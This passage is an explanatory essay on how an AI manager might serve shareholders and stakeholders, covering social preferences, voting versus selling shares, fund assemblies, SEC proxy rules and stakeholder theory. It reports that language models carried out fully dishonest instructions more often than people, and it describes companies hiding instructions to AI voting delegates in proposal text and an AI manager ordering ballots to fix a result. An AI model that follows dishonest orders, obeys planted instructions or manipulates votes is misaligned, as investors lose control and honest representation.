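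Investors' choices with their own savings are better evidence. *Why Do Investors Hold Socially Responsible Mutual Funds?* (Riedl and Smeets, 2017) linked investors' account records to a survey and to experiments with real payments. Investors who held responsible funds expected lower returns from them than from ordinary funds and paid higher fees. People with stronger social preferences were more likely to hold these funds, but Heeb and colleagues note that they didn't invest a larger share of their wealth in them. This also fits the idea of a limited budget for doing good.

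Riedl and Smeets found that the wish to signal virtue also partly explained who invested in responsible funds. A λ estimated from what people own may therefore be too high for a secret ballot, where nobody sees who voted for the clean plan. It may also be too high for harm that the public can't see, such as DuPont's chemical in the drinking water.

In the 2018 vote, men, older members and members with higher incomes were less likely to support the extra goal, while people who voted for parties with greener programmes were more likely to. Only 6.7% of those invited took part. The share of participants who reported voting for the Dutch green party was 4.9 percentage points higher than in the country as a whole. Participants were also older and better paid than the average member, which should have reduced support. These biases partly offset each other, but nobody knows how the other 93% would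 have voted.

The wording of the question made little difference in 2018. The fund asked half of the members whether to "add" the fourth goal and the other half whether to "leave out" the goal, which it described as already planned, and support was about the same. The information that members received in 2025 may have mattered more, by raising support for the increase. Under the plan in *Bringing Democracy to Finance* (Smeets, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), 60% of the participants would learn before voting that 85% of a group of 43 fellow members wanted more impact investing.

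### People with few shares or none

The pension fund gave each member one vote, but companies usually give one vote per share. Suppose one person owns 55% of the factory and nine others own 5% each. If the large owner wants the dirty plan and the others want the clean one, the clean plan would win nine to one with one vote per person, but it loses 55% to 45% with one vote per share. If richer people are less willing to give up profit, as the 2018 vote suggests, counting shares instead of people will make the dirty plan more likely to win.

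Pension funds give some people with modest incomes a stake in companies. Members of the Dutch fund earned an average of about €21,700 a year in 2018, and the law required them to save. But people without savings or pensions have no say, and neither do children or people not yet born. The fishermen may own no shares in the factory, and even an accurate estimate of the owners' λ measures only how much the owners care about the fishermen's loss, not how much the fishermen value their catch.

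### Whether people feel less responsible when a machine decides

The investors and pension fund members in these studies made their choices themselves. Owners who leave decisions to an AI manager may feel less responsible for the damage, and in the Hart–Zingales model they would then give that damage less weight. Hart and Zingales suggest that voting makes responsibility harder to evade, but these owners may never have to vote on the river.

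*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025) reports 13 experiments, with more than 8,000 participants, on how people behave when a machine acts for them. In the basic task, participants reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could make money by lying. Some reported the results themselves, while others instructed a machine to do it.

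| How participants made their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules for the machine | About 75% |
| Chose the data that trained the machine | About half |
| Set a goal for the machine, between accuracy and profit | 12–16% |

Participants who wrote rules had to tell the machine to lie, for example by reporting a six when the die showed a two. Those who set a goal only had to move a dial towards profit, which could produce the same result without an explicit instruction to lie.

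An owner who tells an AI manager to "make a profit" is in a similar position, but the same owner might refuse to sign an order to dump waste in the river. If an owner with a λ of 0.9 feels responsible for only half of the damage when an AI makes the choice, their effective λ is 0.45, and they end up with the dirty plan. The loss of responsibility would matter less where preventing harm is cheap. Even an owner with a λ of 0.2 would have paid for DuPont's incinerator if they felt only half responsible.

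In other experiments, participants gave written instructions to a language model or to another person, and they didn't consistently ask the model to cheat more. This suggests that people behave worse mainly because they can leave the dishonest part unsaid. That was already possible with human executives, whom shareholders have long told to raise profits without asking how. Replacing the executive with an AI might therefore barely reduce shareholders' sense of responsibility, because it may already be weak. But the models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than people did, so an AI is less likely than a human executive to refuse shareholders' careless instructions.

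The percentages themselves don't carry over to shareholders. The participants knew what the die had shown, kept the gains from cheating and did something nearly everyone considers wrong. A shareholder may know nothing about the river, gets only a small part of the profit and may believe that the jobs at the factory justify the damage. Shareholders also act as a group, so each can blame the others as well as the machine.

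Researchers could test how much of the effect remains by giving similar groups of shareholders different ballots. One ballot would ask whether the AI manager should maximize profit, and the other whether the factory should dump its waste in the river to earn an extra 50. For this factory, a yes vote has the same result on either ballot, but if shareholders behave like the participants in the die-roll experiments, many more will vote yes on the first.

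## How shareholders can tell a company what they want

Shareholders in a large company have only crude ways to tell its manager what they want. They can sell their shares, vote at the annual meeting, move their savings to a fund that votes as they would, tell a fund how to vote for them, or answer a poll. The manager can get different answers from these methods even if no shareholder changes their mind.

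### Selling compared with voting

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares selling shares with voting in a mathematical model. Each company starts out dirty and does damage h, which it can prevent at a cost of d. Society gains from cleaning up if h is greater than d, as in the river example, where h is 60 and d is 50.

The model assumes that everyone knows h and d, that each investor owns a tiny part of every company, and that the damage is spread too widely for any investor to notice it personally. Votes bind the company, and investors again vote as if their own vote will decide the result. They follow Hart and Zingales's later rule, which applies the social weight λ to other shareholders' losses as well as to the damage.

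Since every shareholding is tiny, a majority vote produces the best result for society as long as most investors have a λ above zero. In the river example, they would choose the clean plan, but they would choose the dirty plan if cleaning up cost 70. If most investors have a λ of zero, the more profitable plan always wins.

Large shareholders have more to lose. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of DuPont in 1984, so they would have paid $3.8 million of the cost of its $19 million incinerator. An investor with $500,000 spread across the whole US stock market would have paid 19 cents. Using an estimate of $350 million for the damage, Broccardo and colleagues calculate that the family would have preferred to pollute if their λ was below about 0.01, but stress that there is no evidence the family took part in the decision.

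Selling shares has less effect because other investors buy them. In the model, some investors announce that they will hold only clean companies, and some companies clean up to attract their money. But if 20% of investors do this, fewer than 20% of companies clean up. The sellers also earn less, since clean companies are less profitable, so only people with a high λ will sell. Broccardo and colleagues prove that nobody sells unless some investors have a λ of at least ¾ × d/h, which is 0.625 for the river. Unless all investors have a λ that high, some factories stay dirty when all should be clean.

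Selling does better than voting when most investors care only about money. Suppose 40% have a λ of 1 and the rest have a λ of zero. The 40% would lose every vote, but selling all their dirty shares would lead some factories, though fewer than 40%, to clean up. Selling can also do harm. If the waste did only 40 of damage and cost 50 to prevent, a vote would leave the factory dirty, which is best for society, but a large selling campaign might push some factories to prevent it anyway.

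Sellers also have to keep their word, even though they can make more money by quietly buying dirty shares again once a company has cleaned up. But a campaign to sell shares makes the news whenever someone famous joins it, while a vote makes the news at most twice. Selling may therefore do more to change people's values, which the model treats as fixed.

The result in favor of voting depends on what investors consider when they vote. If they considered the damage but ignored the cost to other shareholders, they would vote to spend 70 to prevent 60 of damage. They might also vote differently if they were deciding for many companies at once. Cleaning up one company costs a diversified investor almost nothing, but cleaning up all of them could cost a third of their savings. Broccardo and colleagues show that the number of companies makes no difference if investors mind each dollar lost as much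 as the one before. But people may vote against cleaning up every company if they mind losses more as they get poorer, or if they have a fixed budget for doing good.

### Choosing a fund, choosing a policy or answering a poll

Most Americans who own shares own them through funds, and the fund normally casts the votes. *How to Implement Shareholder Democracy* (Hart, Landemore and Zingales, 2026) estimates that the three largest fund companies, Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street, cast about 29% of the votes at a typical large American company. On a hundred environmental and social proposals from 2021 to 2023, all three voted the same way only 31% of the time. Vanguard opposed 72% of the proposals, while State Street opposed 28%. If all three voted only for whatever they thought would earn investors the most, we would expect them to agree more often.

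An investor can move to a fund with a voting policy they like. This has an advantage over selling a polluter's shares, because the votes go to the new fund instead of to a buyer who may not care about pollution. Broccardo and colleagues imagine a green fund that charges its investors the cost of putting clean plans to a vote. If a proposal costs c, people with a λ above c/(h − d) will join, provided they expect most other shareholders to support it. In the river example, a proposal that cost 2 would attract investors with a λ above 0.2. Many people, though, save through a workplace plan that offers few funds.

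With pass-through voting, investors stay in the same fund and tell it how to vote their part of the shares. Individuals usually choose from a short list of general policies. Only 2% of the individual investors to whom Vanguard offered a choice made one, and 40% of those handed the decision back to Vanguard, so about 1.2% chose another policy. Hart and colleagues attribute this to rational apathy. An index fund may hold 500 companies, and studying their proposals takes hours, while one small investor's vote almost never changes a result. The fund decides how to vote the shares of everyone who doesn't choose, without learning what those investors want.

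A poll is cheaper because a fund needs to question only a sample of its investors, but the people who answer may know little about the issue. For example, the charity Oxfam asked Pfizer and Moderna to share their Covid-19 vaccine patents with African countries, and its proposals won 27.3% and 24% of the votes, respectively. To answer a poll about this well, an investor would need to know how many lives sharing the patents would save and how it would affect future research, and few people would find that out just to answer a questionnaire.

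### An assembly of investors chosen by lottery

Hart and colleagues propose that a fund instead pay a small group of its investors to study such questions. Investors who want to cast their own votes can opt out. The others get lottery tickets in proportion to the money they have in the fund, and the fund draws 150 tickets to fill the group. Nobody can win more than one seat. If someone declines, the organizers draw a similar person instead. Investors with more money in the fund are more likely to win a seat, but each member of the group has one vote.

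Assembly members receive $200 a day plus expenses and meet for two weekends in the fall, before the next year's round of annual meetings. On the first weekend, they discuss possible topics in groups of ten, and then everyone together picks at least two. A committee of members chooses the experts and the reading material. After a month to study, the assembly meets again to debate and vote on guidelines for the fund.

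The assembly deals with environmental, social and political questions in which money conflicts with other values, such as whether to accept a slightly lower return so that farm animals suffer less. It doesn't decide technical matters, such as how to protect a company against changes in interest rates. Its guidelines can be vague ("prevent undue animal suffering") or exact. In one of the article's examples, the fund would support cuts in carbon dioxide emissions that cost up to $100 a ton. At first the fund could overrule the assembly, but it would have to explain its reasons in detail.

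An AI manager could apply an exact guideline directly. If the factory's owners agreed to give up to 90 cents of profit to prevent a dollar of damage, the manager would choose the clean plan because it costs about 83 cents per dollar of damage prevented.

The whole process would cost about $1.1 million a year. Vanguard has $1.2 trillion in funds that follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies, so an investor with $10,000 in them would pay less than a cent a year. A bigger worry is that 150 people may not reflect the views of millions. In an assembly of that size, a position that 49% of investors support would win a simple majority more than a third of the time. Hart and colleagues would therefore require 60%, which such a position would almost never reach. But this also protects the status quo, because a position that 55% of investors support would reach 60% only about one time in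 eight.

The Dutch pension fund for retail workers tried this idea in early 2024, when it held an assembly before its vote on impact investing. The fund drew 55 members by lot, and they approved 49 advisory proposals for the board. The trial shows that ordinary savers will do this work. It is weaker evidence that an assembly can control a fund, because the board can choose which proposals to act on.

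Critics of such assemblies doubt that randomly chosen people are competent to decide. Hart and colleagues reply that experts can estimate what humane treatment of animals would cost, but have no special authority on whether it is worth the money. In France, economists urged a citizens' assembly on climate to support a carbon tax. Its members rejected the tax as unfair but took expert advice on other matters. Hart and colleagues' reply is convincing when experts agree on the facts, but if they disagree, for example about how much damage a chemical does, the members who choose the experts may also determine the decision.

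Companies would have good reason to try to influence 150 people who direct so many votes, so Hart and colleagues would keep members' names and ballots secret. They also point out that members have no political career to protect, and that the firms now advising funds on how to vote have conflicts of interest. Some of these firms sell consulting services to the companies they assess, and research has found that these contracts influence their advice.

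Hart and colleagues think self-selection is the weakest point of their plan. Environmentalists will be keen to join an assembly about the environment, so members would choose the topics only after the lottery. Good pay would help poorer investors to attend. The fund could also survey all its investors beforehand and pick members whose opinions match those of the whole group. Even then, people who enjoy public debate would probably be more likely to accept a place.

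An assembly might also outrage some of the people it represents. For example, a Catholic investor who had ignored it for years might learn that it supported access to abortion. Hart and colleagues would let such investors take back their votes even after the assembly had decided. But large investors could then try to sway the assembly and, if they failed, take back their votes.

Finally, companies might ignore the guidelines, because shareholder proposals of this kind are only advisory. Hart and colleagues answer that a fund can vote against the directors of a company that ignores them. When State Street campaigned for more women on boards and the other two large fund companies joined in, 495 American companies added at least one female director.

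### When the owners' answers don't add up

Even perfect information about each owner would not always show which plan serves the owners best. Suppose three people own equal parts of the factory, with λs of 0.5, 0.85 and 0.9. Under Hart and Zingales's 2017 rule, an owner votes for the clean plan if their λ is above 5/6. The table shows how much each owner thinks the whole company is worth under each plan.

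| | λ | Clean plan | Dirty plan | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First owner | 0.5 | 100 | 120 | Dirty |
| Second owner | 0.85 | 100 | 99 | Clean |
| Third owner | 0.9 | 100 | 96 | Clean |
| Average | 0.75 | 100 | 105 | |

The clean plan wins by two votes to one, but the dirty plan has the higher average value because the first owner strongly prefers it and the other two only slightly prefer the clean plan. A vote doesn't measure how strongly each owner prefers a plan. "Maximize shareholder welfare" could therefore mean choosing the plan with the most votes or the one with the highest average value, and whoever writes an AI manager's instructions has to specify which.

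Averaging takes strength of feeling into account, but it assumes that we can compare one person's conscience with another's. It also rewards exaggeration, unlike a vote between two plans, in which nobody gains by lying. If owners knew that the manager would average their answers, the first might claim a λ of 0 and the others a λ of 1. The average would be 0.67, whatever they believed.

The owners could also bargain. Since each owns a third, the dirty plan is worth 6.7 more to the first owner, and the other two would need only 1.7 in total to compensate them. In the model they would accept the money, but real people might see it as a bribe.

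The conflict disappears if the owners' concern for others includes their fellow shareholders, as it does in *Exit versus Voice*. Someone who owns a third of the factory then votes for the clean plan if their λ is above 0.625, and the average λ of 0.75 is also above that threshold. So the best plan for these owners can depend on whether they count each other among the people they care about.

Voting by shares instead of people adds to the difficulty, because it lets a majority owner decide alone, and that owner has the most reason to choose profit. Under the same later rule, an owner with 51% of the factory needs a λ above 0.72 to choose the clean plan, while a very small owner needs a λ close to zero.

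With three or more plans, a vote may have no stable winner. Suppose the factory could also follow the dirty plan and pay the fishermen 60, leaving a profit of 90. One owner loves the river. Another wants to save jobs that only the dirty technology provides, but would like the fishermen to be paid. The third wants money.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| River lover | Clean | Dirty and pay | Dirty |
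| Job saver | Dirty and pay | Dirty | Clean |
| Profit seeker | Dirty | Clean | Dirty and pay |

Clean beats dirty-and-pay by two votes to one, dirty-and-pay beats dirty, and dirty beats clean. Economists call this a Condorcet cycle. Whoever sets the order of the votes can pick the result. For instance, a manager who wanted the dirty plan would first ask the owners to choose between the other two, then put the winner against the dirty plan. A cycle can't happen if the owners look only at profit and damage and differ only in their λ, because the owner with the middle λ is then always on the winning side. It becomes possible once they also care about different things, such as jobs. An AI manager that drafted the ballots could quickly work out which order would produce a particular result, so owners would be wise to set the order themselves.

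### What American rules allow

In the United States, shareholders can put a question to a shareholder vote mainly because Rule 14a-8, a federal rule from the 1940s, requires companies to include qualifying shareholder proposals in the voting materials they send out. The rule may not last much longer.

Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, used to tell companies in advance whether they would object if the company left out a shareholder proposal. They stopped answering most of these requests in November 2025 and stopped completely in August 2026 (Keel, May and colleagues, 2026, *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*). Shareholders filed about 20% fewer proposals in the 2025–2026 season, according to Altiorem's *Shareholder proposals and corporate governance in a season of regulatory uncertainty*, and more of them went to court. Support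 for the proposals that reached a vote rose to 27.9% (Randall, 2026, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*). This may be because the weakest proposals disappeared, rather than because shareholders changed their minds.

On September 16, the SEC (2026) proposed to abolish the rule, arguing that it exceeds the commission's authority and intrudes on state law. State law and each company's documents would then determine whether shareholders can make proposals. A second change would let management vote shareholders' shares on some proposals that it had left off the ballot form, unless those shareholders refused permission. In *Lobby Day*, a guide for people campaigning to save the rule, McRitchie (2026) objects that silence would count as consent.

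McRitchie also complains that the SEC counted savings of $39.6 million a year but put no dollar value on any benefit. Some of McRitchie's evidence for the rule is about market value, such as a finding that share prices rise by 1.3% when a governance proposal passes. For shareholder welfare, the greater loss would be that owners who care about a river could no longer count on being able to ask the other owners about it. Comments closed on November 20, and the SEC could make a final decision before the 2027 season. The rule is still in force, and the law firm Haynes Boone, in *SEC Ends Shareholder Proposal No Action Reviews* (2026), expects lawsuits over any repeal.

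The SEC has also made it easier for funds not to vote. On December 2, it told investment advisers that they don't have to vote all their clients' shares (Almazora, 2026, *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*). The guidance accepts both pass-through voting and mirror voting, in which a fund splits its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders.

Mirror voting can change the result of a vote, even though it sounds neutral. Suppose index funds hold 30 of the factory's 100 shares, and the people who invest in the funds would vote those shares 20 to 10 for the clean plan. The other shareholders favor the dirty plan by 38 to 32. If everyone's wishes counted, the clean plan would win by 52 to 48. Under mirror voting, the funds copy the other shareholders' split, so the dirty plan wins by about 54 to 46.

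Companies are trying to collect more votes from individual shareholders. *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (Hunter, 2026) reports that holders of about a quarter of Goldman Sachs's shares skipped a 2025 vote on $80 million in bonuses for two executives. In September 2025, SEC staff allowed ExxonMobil to offer individual shareholders a standing instruction to vote as the board recommends. *Shareholder Engagement in Flux* (Nowell, Barros and colleagues, 2026) lists such retail voting programs among the changes affecting the 2026 proxy season. A standing instruction raises turnout, but the board learns from it only that the shareholder trusts the board. If an AI manager drafted the board's recommendations, those votes would support whatever the AI proposed.

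### AI systems that advise and vote

Funds that vote at thousands of meetings have long relied on proxy advisers, mainly ISS and Glass Lewis, to study proposals and recommend votes. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset-management arm decided to stop using them in the United States (Reuters, *JPMorgan’s asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US*, 2026). It replaced them with Proxy IQ, an internal AI platform. According to *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026), Proxy IQ analyzes data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers. Glass Lewis agreed in September to merge with Clarity AI, a sustainability data company (Dina, *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre*, 2026).

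Proxy IQ advises JPMorgan's managers, so it doesn't bring their votes closer to what their investors want. But similar systems could make it much cheaper for a fund to follow many different policies. A fund could apply one assembly's guidelines to every proposal and let investors who disagree choose another set. Someone at the fund would still have to check the results. The SEC's chairman said in December that advisers remain responsible for their votes when they use proxy advisory firms, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026), and it would be odd to hold them less responsible when they use their own software.

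AI could also vote on behalf of individual investors. An investor would tell an AI delegate about their values, and it would read every proposal and vote as it predicted they would. This would largely solve shareholder apathy, provided the predictions were accurate.

The closest tests come from politics and social surveys. Gudiño-Rosero, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, trained language models on Brazilians' choices between policy proposals. The models correctly predicted the same people's other choices 69% to 76% of the time, and did better for liberal and college-educated people. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, gave a model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The model predicted their answers to a standard survey 85% as accurately as they reproduced those answers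 themselves two weeks later. Current models may do better, but shareholder proposals are less familiar than opinion survey questions, and few investors will sit through a two-hour interview.

Random mistakes would do little harm in a large vote. If 60% of equal shareholders want the clean plan and delegates misread a quarter of the people on each side, the clean plan still wins with 55% of the votes. Mistakes that favor one side are much worse. If delegates misread a quarter of the people who want the clean plan but only 5% of the others, the clean plan gets 47% and loses. A delegate that voted for profit by default would make this kind of mistake.

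A company could also try to manipulate delegates. It writes much of the material they would read, and it could test different wordings on the same models until one won their votes. It might also hide instructions to the AI in the text. Human voters can be fooled too, but a trick that worked on one copy of a delegate would probably work on a million. If most investors used the same delegate, its developer could also gain the kind of influence that critics now object to in proxy advisers and large funds.

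A delegate might accurately predict investors' first opinions but miss how they would vote after careful thought. Members of the Dutch assembly changed how they judged investments after three days of discussion. If a delegate instead voted as it predicted investors would after careful thought, they would find its votes hard to check. A fund could test its delegates by regularly choosing a few investors by lot, giving them time and good information, and comparing their votes with the ones their delegates had cast.

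## The case for counting stakeholders as well as owners

The people who fish below the factory have no say in shareholder votes unless they buy shares. Supporters of the stakeholder view think the company should still consider their losses. The management scholar R. Edward Freeman, whose 1984 book made the idea popular, defined a stakeholder as "any group or individual who can affect or is affected by" an organization's pursuit of its goals. In *Directors’ duties in the age of agentic artificial intelligence*, the legal scholar Ahern (2026) uses this definition to ask what boards owe to workers replaced by AI.

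Support for counting stakeholders as well as owners varies by country. Magill, Quinzii and Rochet (2015), in *A Theory of the Stakeholder Corporation*, cite a survey published in 1995 that asked chief executives whether a company should serve all its stakeholders or put its shareholders first. In Japan 97% chose stakeholders, as did 84% in Germany, while 76% in the United States and 70% in the United Kingdom chose shareholders.

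### Three claims with the same name

People use the name "stakeholder theory" for several claims, and it is possible to accept one and reject the others.

The business case is that treating stakeholders well makes a company more valuable in the long run. For example, a factory that pays its suppliers on time may get better service. Friedman could have accepted this, since it is advice about how to make money. This argument also gives the manager no reason to protect the river if the fishermen can't harm the company.

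Thomas Donaldson and Lee Preston argued in 1995 that stakeholder theory rests above all on the moral claim that a company owes its stakeholders something for their own sake. According to the summary in TheorizeIt's *Stakeholder theory*, they thought the theory also described companies and helped to study what makes them perform well, but they held that every stakeholder's interests have value in themselves. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Shareholders vs. Stakeholders Debate* explains that this view requires managers to balance the interests of all groups, even when doing so lowers shareholders' returns.

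The control claim is that shareholders shouldn't have all the power. In 1999 Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout described a company as a team of investors, workers and others who each contribute something they can't easily take back. No member wants to be at the mercy of another, so they hand control to a board. Blair and Stout call the directors "mediating hierarchs" (quoted in Ahern), who balance the members' interests well enough to keep the team together. German law goes further and gives workers' representatives seats on the supervisory boards of large companies.

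Sharing control doesn't guarantee that a company will meet its moral obligations. If the dirty plan protected jobs at the factory, workers on the board might vote for it, and the fishermen would be no better off.

### Skills that are worth little elsewhere

The economic argument for counting stakeholders starts with gaps in contracts. Workers and suppliers often make investments that pay off only within one business relationship, such as learning to use an unusual machine or building a warehouse next to a customer's plant. Economists call these relationship-specific investments. The company may promise to reward them, but a contract can't cover everything that might happen, and a court can't easily judge how well somebody has learned a job.

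Suppose a factory offers a technician a one-year job. Without training, the technician's work is worth $50,000 to the factory, and the technician can earn that much anywhere. Learning the factory's machines would take unpaid evenings that the technician values at $15,000. Afterward, the technician's work would be worth $80,000 to the factory but still only $50,000 elsewhere. The manager promises to pay $70,000 after the training.

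| Thousands of dollars | Technician, after the cost of training | Company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Training, promise kept | 55 | 10 | 65 |
| Training, promise broken, technician stays for 51 | 36 | 29 | 65 |
| Training, promise broken, technician quits | 35 | 0 | 35 |

Once the technician has trained, the manager can offer $51,000. The technician's best alternative pays $50,000, so it makes sense to stay. The company gains $19,000 at the technician's expense, and the total doesn't change. Society loses when technicians expect this and refuse to train, which reduces the total from $65,000 to $50,000. In this example, they will train only if they think the company is at least 74% likely to keep its promise.

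A manager who cares only about profit may still keep promises. If the factory needs a new technician every year and nobody would agree to train after it broke a promise, breaking one would cost it $10,000 a year from then on. At an interest rate of 5%, that loss is worth $200,000 today, far more than the $19,000 the factory would gain. But if the factory expected to hire only two more technicians, the future loss would be worth less than $19,000, and breaking the promise would be profitable. The business case for treating workers well is weakest at companies that will soon stop needing them.

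### Promises and takeovers

In *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers*, Shleifer and Summers (1988) argued that shareholders can get around this problem by appointing managers who will keep promises even when it costs money. These might be people who spent decades at the company and feel loyal to those who helped them rise. Workers will then invest in their jobs, which makes the shares more valuable even though the managers don't always try to make shareholders richer.

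The arrangement gives a bidder the kind of opportunity that Hart and Zingales later described. Once the workers have made their investments, keeping the promises only costs the company money, so a bidder can buy it, remove the loyal managers and cut pay.

Shleifer and Summers imagine three takeovers that each raise the share price by 25%. At an oil company, the buyer lays off workers who immediately find equally good jobs, so society gains. At an airline, the buyer cuts wages by 30%, and most of the shareholders' gain is the workers' loss. At a third company, the buyer dismisses senior staff who had been promised jobs for life and closes factories that small towns depend on. Shops and bars go bankrupt, and workers at other companies become less willing to trust their employers. Because the share price rises equally in all three cases, it is a poor guide to whether a takeover benefits society.

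They also show why pay could explain so much of the gain. Their typical company has sales of $100, pays 14 workers $5 each, spends $20 on materials and earns $10. With a cost of capital of 10%, it is worth $100. Overpaying the workers by 5% would reduce profit by $3.50 and the company's value to $65. If managers instead put half the profit into projects worth half their cost, the value would fall to about $75. Because payroll is so much larger than profit, a small pay cut can be worth more to a bidder than ending a lot of waste.

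This arithmetic shows that transfers from workers could be large, but not that most takeovers depend on them. Also, some high wages don't result from a promise. A company may overpay because its managers want to avoid arguments, and cutting that pay would hurt the workers without breaking any agreement.

Breaking promises can waste skills as well as transfer money. Shleifer and Summers give the example of flight attendants who earn $15 an hour, are worth $10 an hour to their airline and could earn $5 elsewhere. A new owner would gain by keeping them at any wage below $10. But the attendants don't know what they are worth to the airline and no longer trust it to tell them, so they may hold out for more and end up leaving for $5 jobs.

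Economists usually reply that contracts and laws protect workers and suppliers, while shareholders have only their control of the company. Tirole (2000) points out in *Corporate Governance* that nobody had worked out this reply in detail. He defines corporate governance as the design of institutions that make managers take account of all stakeholders' welfare, which is unusual for an economist. Under that definition, shareholder control is one possible design, and its supporters have to show that it works better than the others.

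### Risks that customers and workers share

A company's customers can also suffer from decisions that make sense for its shareholders. Suppose a $30,000 refit would prevent the island's ferry from breaking down. The breakdown would cost the company $20,000 in lost fares and its passengers $25,000 in missed work and spoiled food. A manager who maximizes profit won't pay for the refit, although it would prevent $45,000 of losses.

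Magill and colleagues model a large company that can spend money to make a production failure less likely. When production fails, output drops, prices rise and wages fall. Shareholders ignore the harm to customers and workers, so the company spends too little on prevention. A government could subsidize the spending, but it would have trouble telling useful maintenance from other expenses. Magill and colleagues suggest that the manager instead maximize the sum of profit, the workers' gain from having their jobs and the customers' gain from buying the product. If there is only one company in the market, this produces the best possible result. Maximizing the sum also removes the reason to overcharge. The higher ferry fare cost passengers more than it earned the company, so a manager who counted both would not raise the fare.

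The result changes when companies compete. If one ferry breaks down, its rival gains passengers. A company that counts its own customers and workers but ignores its rival's gain will spend too much on preventing breakdowns. Magill and colleagues find that giving customers and workers less weight than shareholders is then better than giving all three equal weight.

Stakeholders' interests can also conflict with each other. *Stakeholder Capitalism, Corporate Governance and Firm Value* (Allen, Carletti and Marquez, 2007) models companies that care about employees and suppliers as well as shareholders. Such companies charge higher prices and produce less, and they can be worth more as a result. This gives some support to the business case for counting stakeholders, but the increase in value comes at customers' expense.

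### The river when outsiders count fully

Under shareholder welfare, the fishermen's loss matters only as much as the owners care about it. Under stakeholder welfare with equal weights, the manager subtracts the full 60 regardless of how the owners feel, so the clean plan wins 100 to 90.

The two objectives agree if the owners all have a λ of 1. They can disagree even when the owners care quite a lot about the damage. If staying clean cost only 40, owners with a λ of 0.5 would still vote for the dirty plan under Hart and Zingales's 2017 rule, because they count only half of the damage, or 30. But a manager who counted all of it would stay clean.

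Counting everyone doesn't always protect the river. Suppose the dirty plan also preserves jobs worth 15 more to the workers than anything else they could find. Its total is then 150 − 60 + 15, or 105, and a manager who weighs everyone equally will pollute. Someone who thinks the fishermen have a right to clean water would object to this calculation as strongly as to Friedman's, because a large enough gain for other people could still justify ruining their catch.

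Magill and colleagues would count as stakeholders only groups close enough to the company for their gains and losses to be measured. They think government should deal with harm to people scattered across the economy. Under their approach, 500 fishermen on one river might qualify, but the victims of a company's carbon emissions would not.

### Several goals and no score

The economist Michael Jensen made the best-known objection to stakeholder theory in 2001. He argued that a manager told to serve several groups, with no rule for trading one group's gain against another's loss, effectively has no goal. The manager can defend the clean plan by citing the fishermen and the dirty plan by citing the workers, so the board can't call either choice wrong. In a passage that Magill and colleagues quote, Jensen warned that managers could spend the company's money on "their own favorite causes". He wanted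 them to maximize the company's long-run value and to treat stakeholders well as a means to that end.

Tirole takes the objection seriously and adds two more. First, investors may refuse to finance a company they don't control. Suppose a business costs 100 to start and will bring in 130, but workers with a share of control would probably use 40 to protect jobs. Investors can count on only 90, so they won't put up the 100, and the jobs are never created. Second, shared control can lead to deadlock, for example if workers block every layoff and investors block every raise. Tirole concludes that shareholder control does better on all these points but biases decisions against everyone else. Possible remedies include contract terms that restrict what shareholders can do, ways for stakeholders to leave without losing much, and a wider legal duty for directors.

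Jensen's argument applies only to multiple goals with no rule for combining them. "Maximize profit minus damage" is a single objective with two parts, and it gives a definite answer in the river case. The damage is hard to measure, though, because the fishermen's loss, unlike a share, has no market price.

Magill and colleagues propose creating such prices for customers and workers. A company would issue tradable rights to work for it or buy from it, and its manager would maximize the total value of the rights and the shares. In the training example, a technician who expects the company to keep its promise is $5,000 better off than elsewhere, so the right to the job would sell for up to $5,000. If the company became known for breaking promises, the right would become worthless and the manager's score would fall. But the price depends on the buyer who values the right least. If some workers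 would lose far more than others by leaving, the total value of the rights will understate what the workers have at stake.

### What companies did after promising to serve everyone

In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an association of the heads of large American companies. It committed them to "deliver value" to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The Roundtable had previously said that a board's main duty was to shareholders, and newspapers called the statement a historic change.

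Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, followed 128 public companies for two years after their chief executives signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement, which promised to deliver value to all stakeholders. They read more than 600 corporate documents, including the guidelines that tell directors what to aim for. Of the 105 companies that updated their guidelines in that time, only nine changed the wording about corporate purpose, and 57 kept wording that put shareholders first. Apple updated its guidelines on the first anniversary of the statement and kept a sentence about serving "the long-term interests of the shareholders".

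Shareholders of 26 of the companies filed proposals asking what the company was doing to carry out the statement. All 26 companies opposed the proposals. Most replied explicitly that signing had not required any change, and none accepted that it had. The companies commonly paid directors partly in shares, and Bebchuk and Tallarita found no case in which directors' pay depended on how the company treated any group other than shareholders. In an earlier survey, they had found that chief executives generally signed without asking their boards, which suggests the executives did not think they were changing the company's purpose.

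These documents are good evidence of what the companies committed to, but weaker evidence of how they treated people, because a company can raise wages without rewriting its guidelines. *An assessment of the business roundtable's corporation purpose redefinition* found very limited evidence of actual improvements, while executives' pay rose significantly. The pay may have risen for other reasons.

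Some signatories may have believed in the business case. If they thought they were already doing as much for stakeholders as shareholders' long-term interests allowed, they had nothing to change. In that case, though, the statement added nothing for anyone whose interests conflicted with the shareholders'. Bebchuk and Tallarita worry that such pledges do harm by giving managers an excuse to resist shareholders and by persuading the public that regulation is unnecessary.

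Their findings are a strong reason not to rely on managers' goodwill. The findings don't refute the moral claim, since people often fail to meet their obligations, and they don't cover cases where stakeholders have real power. Someone who accepts the moral claim could conclude that the fishermen need an enforceable right or a seat on the board.

### Whether an AI manager could keep score

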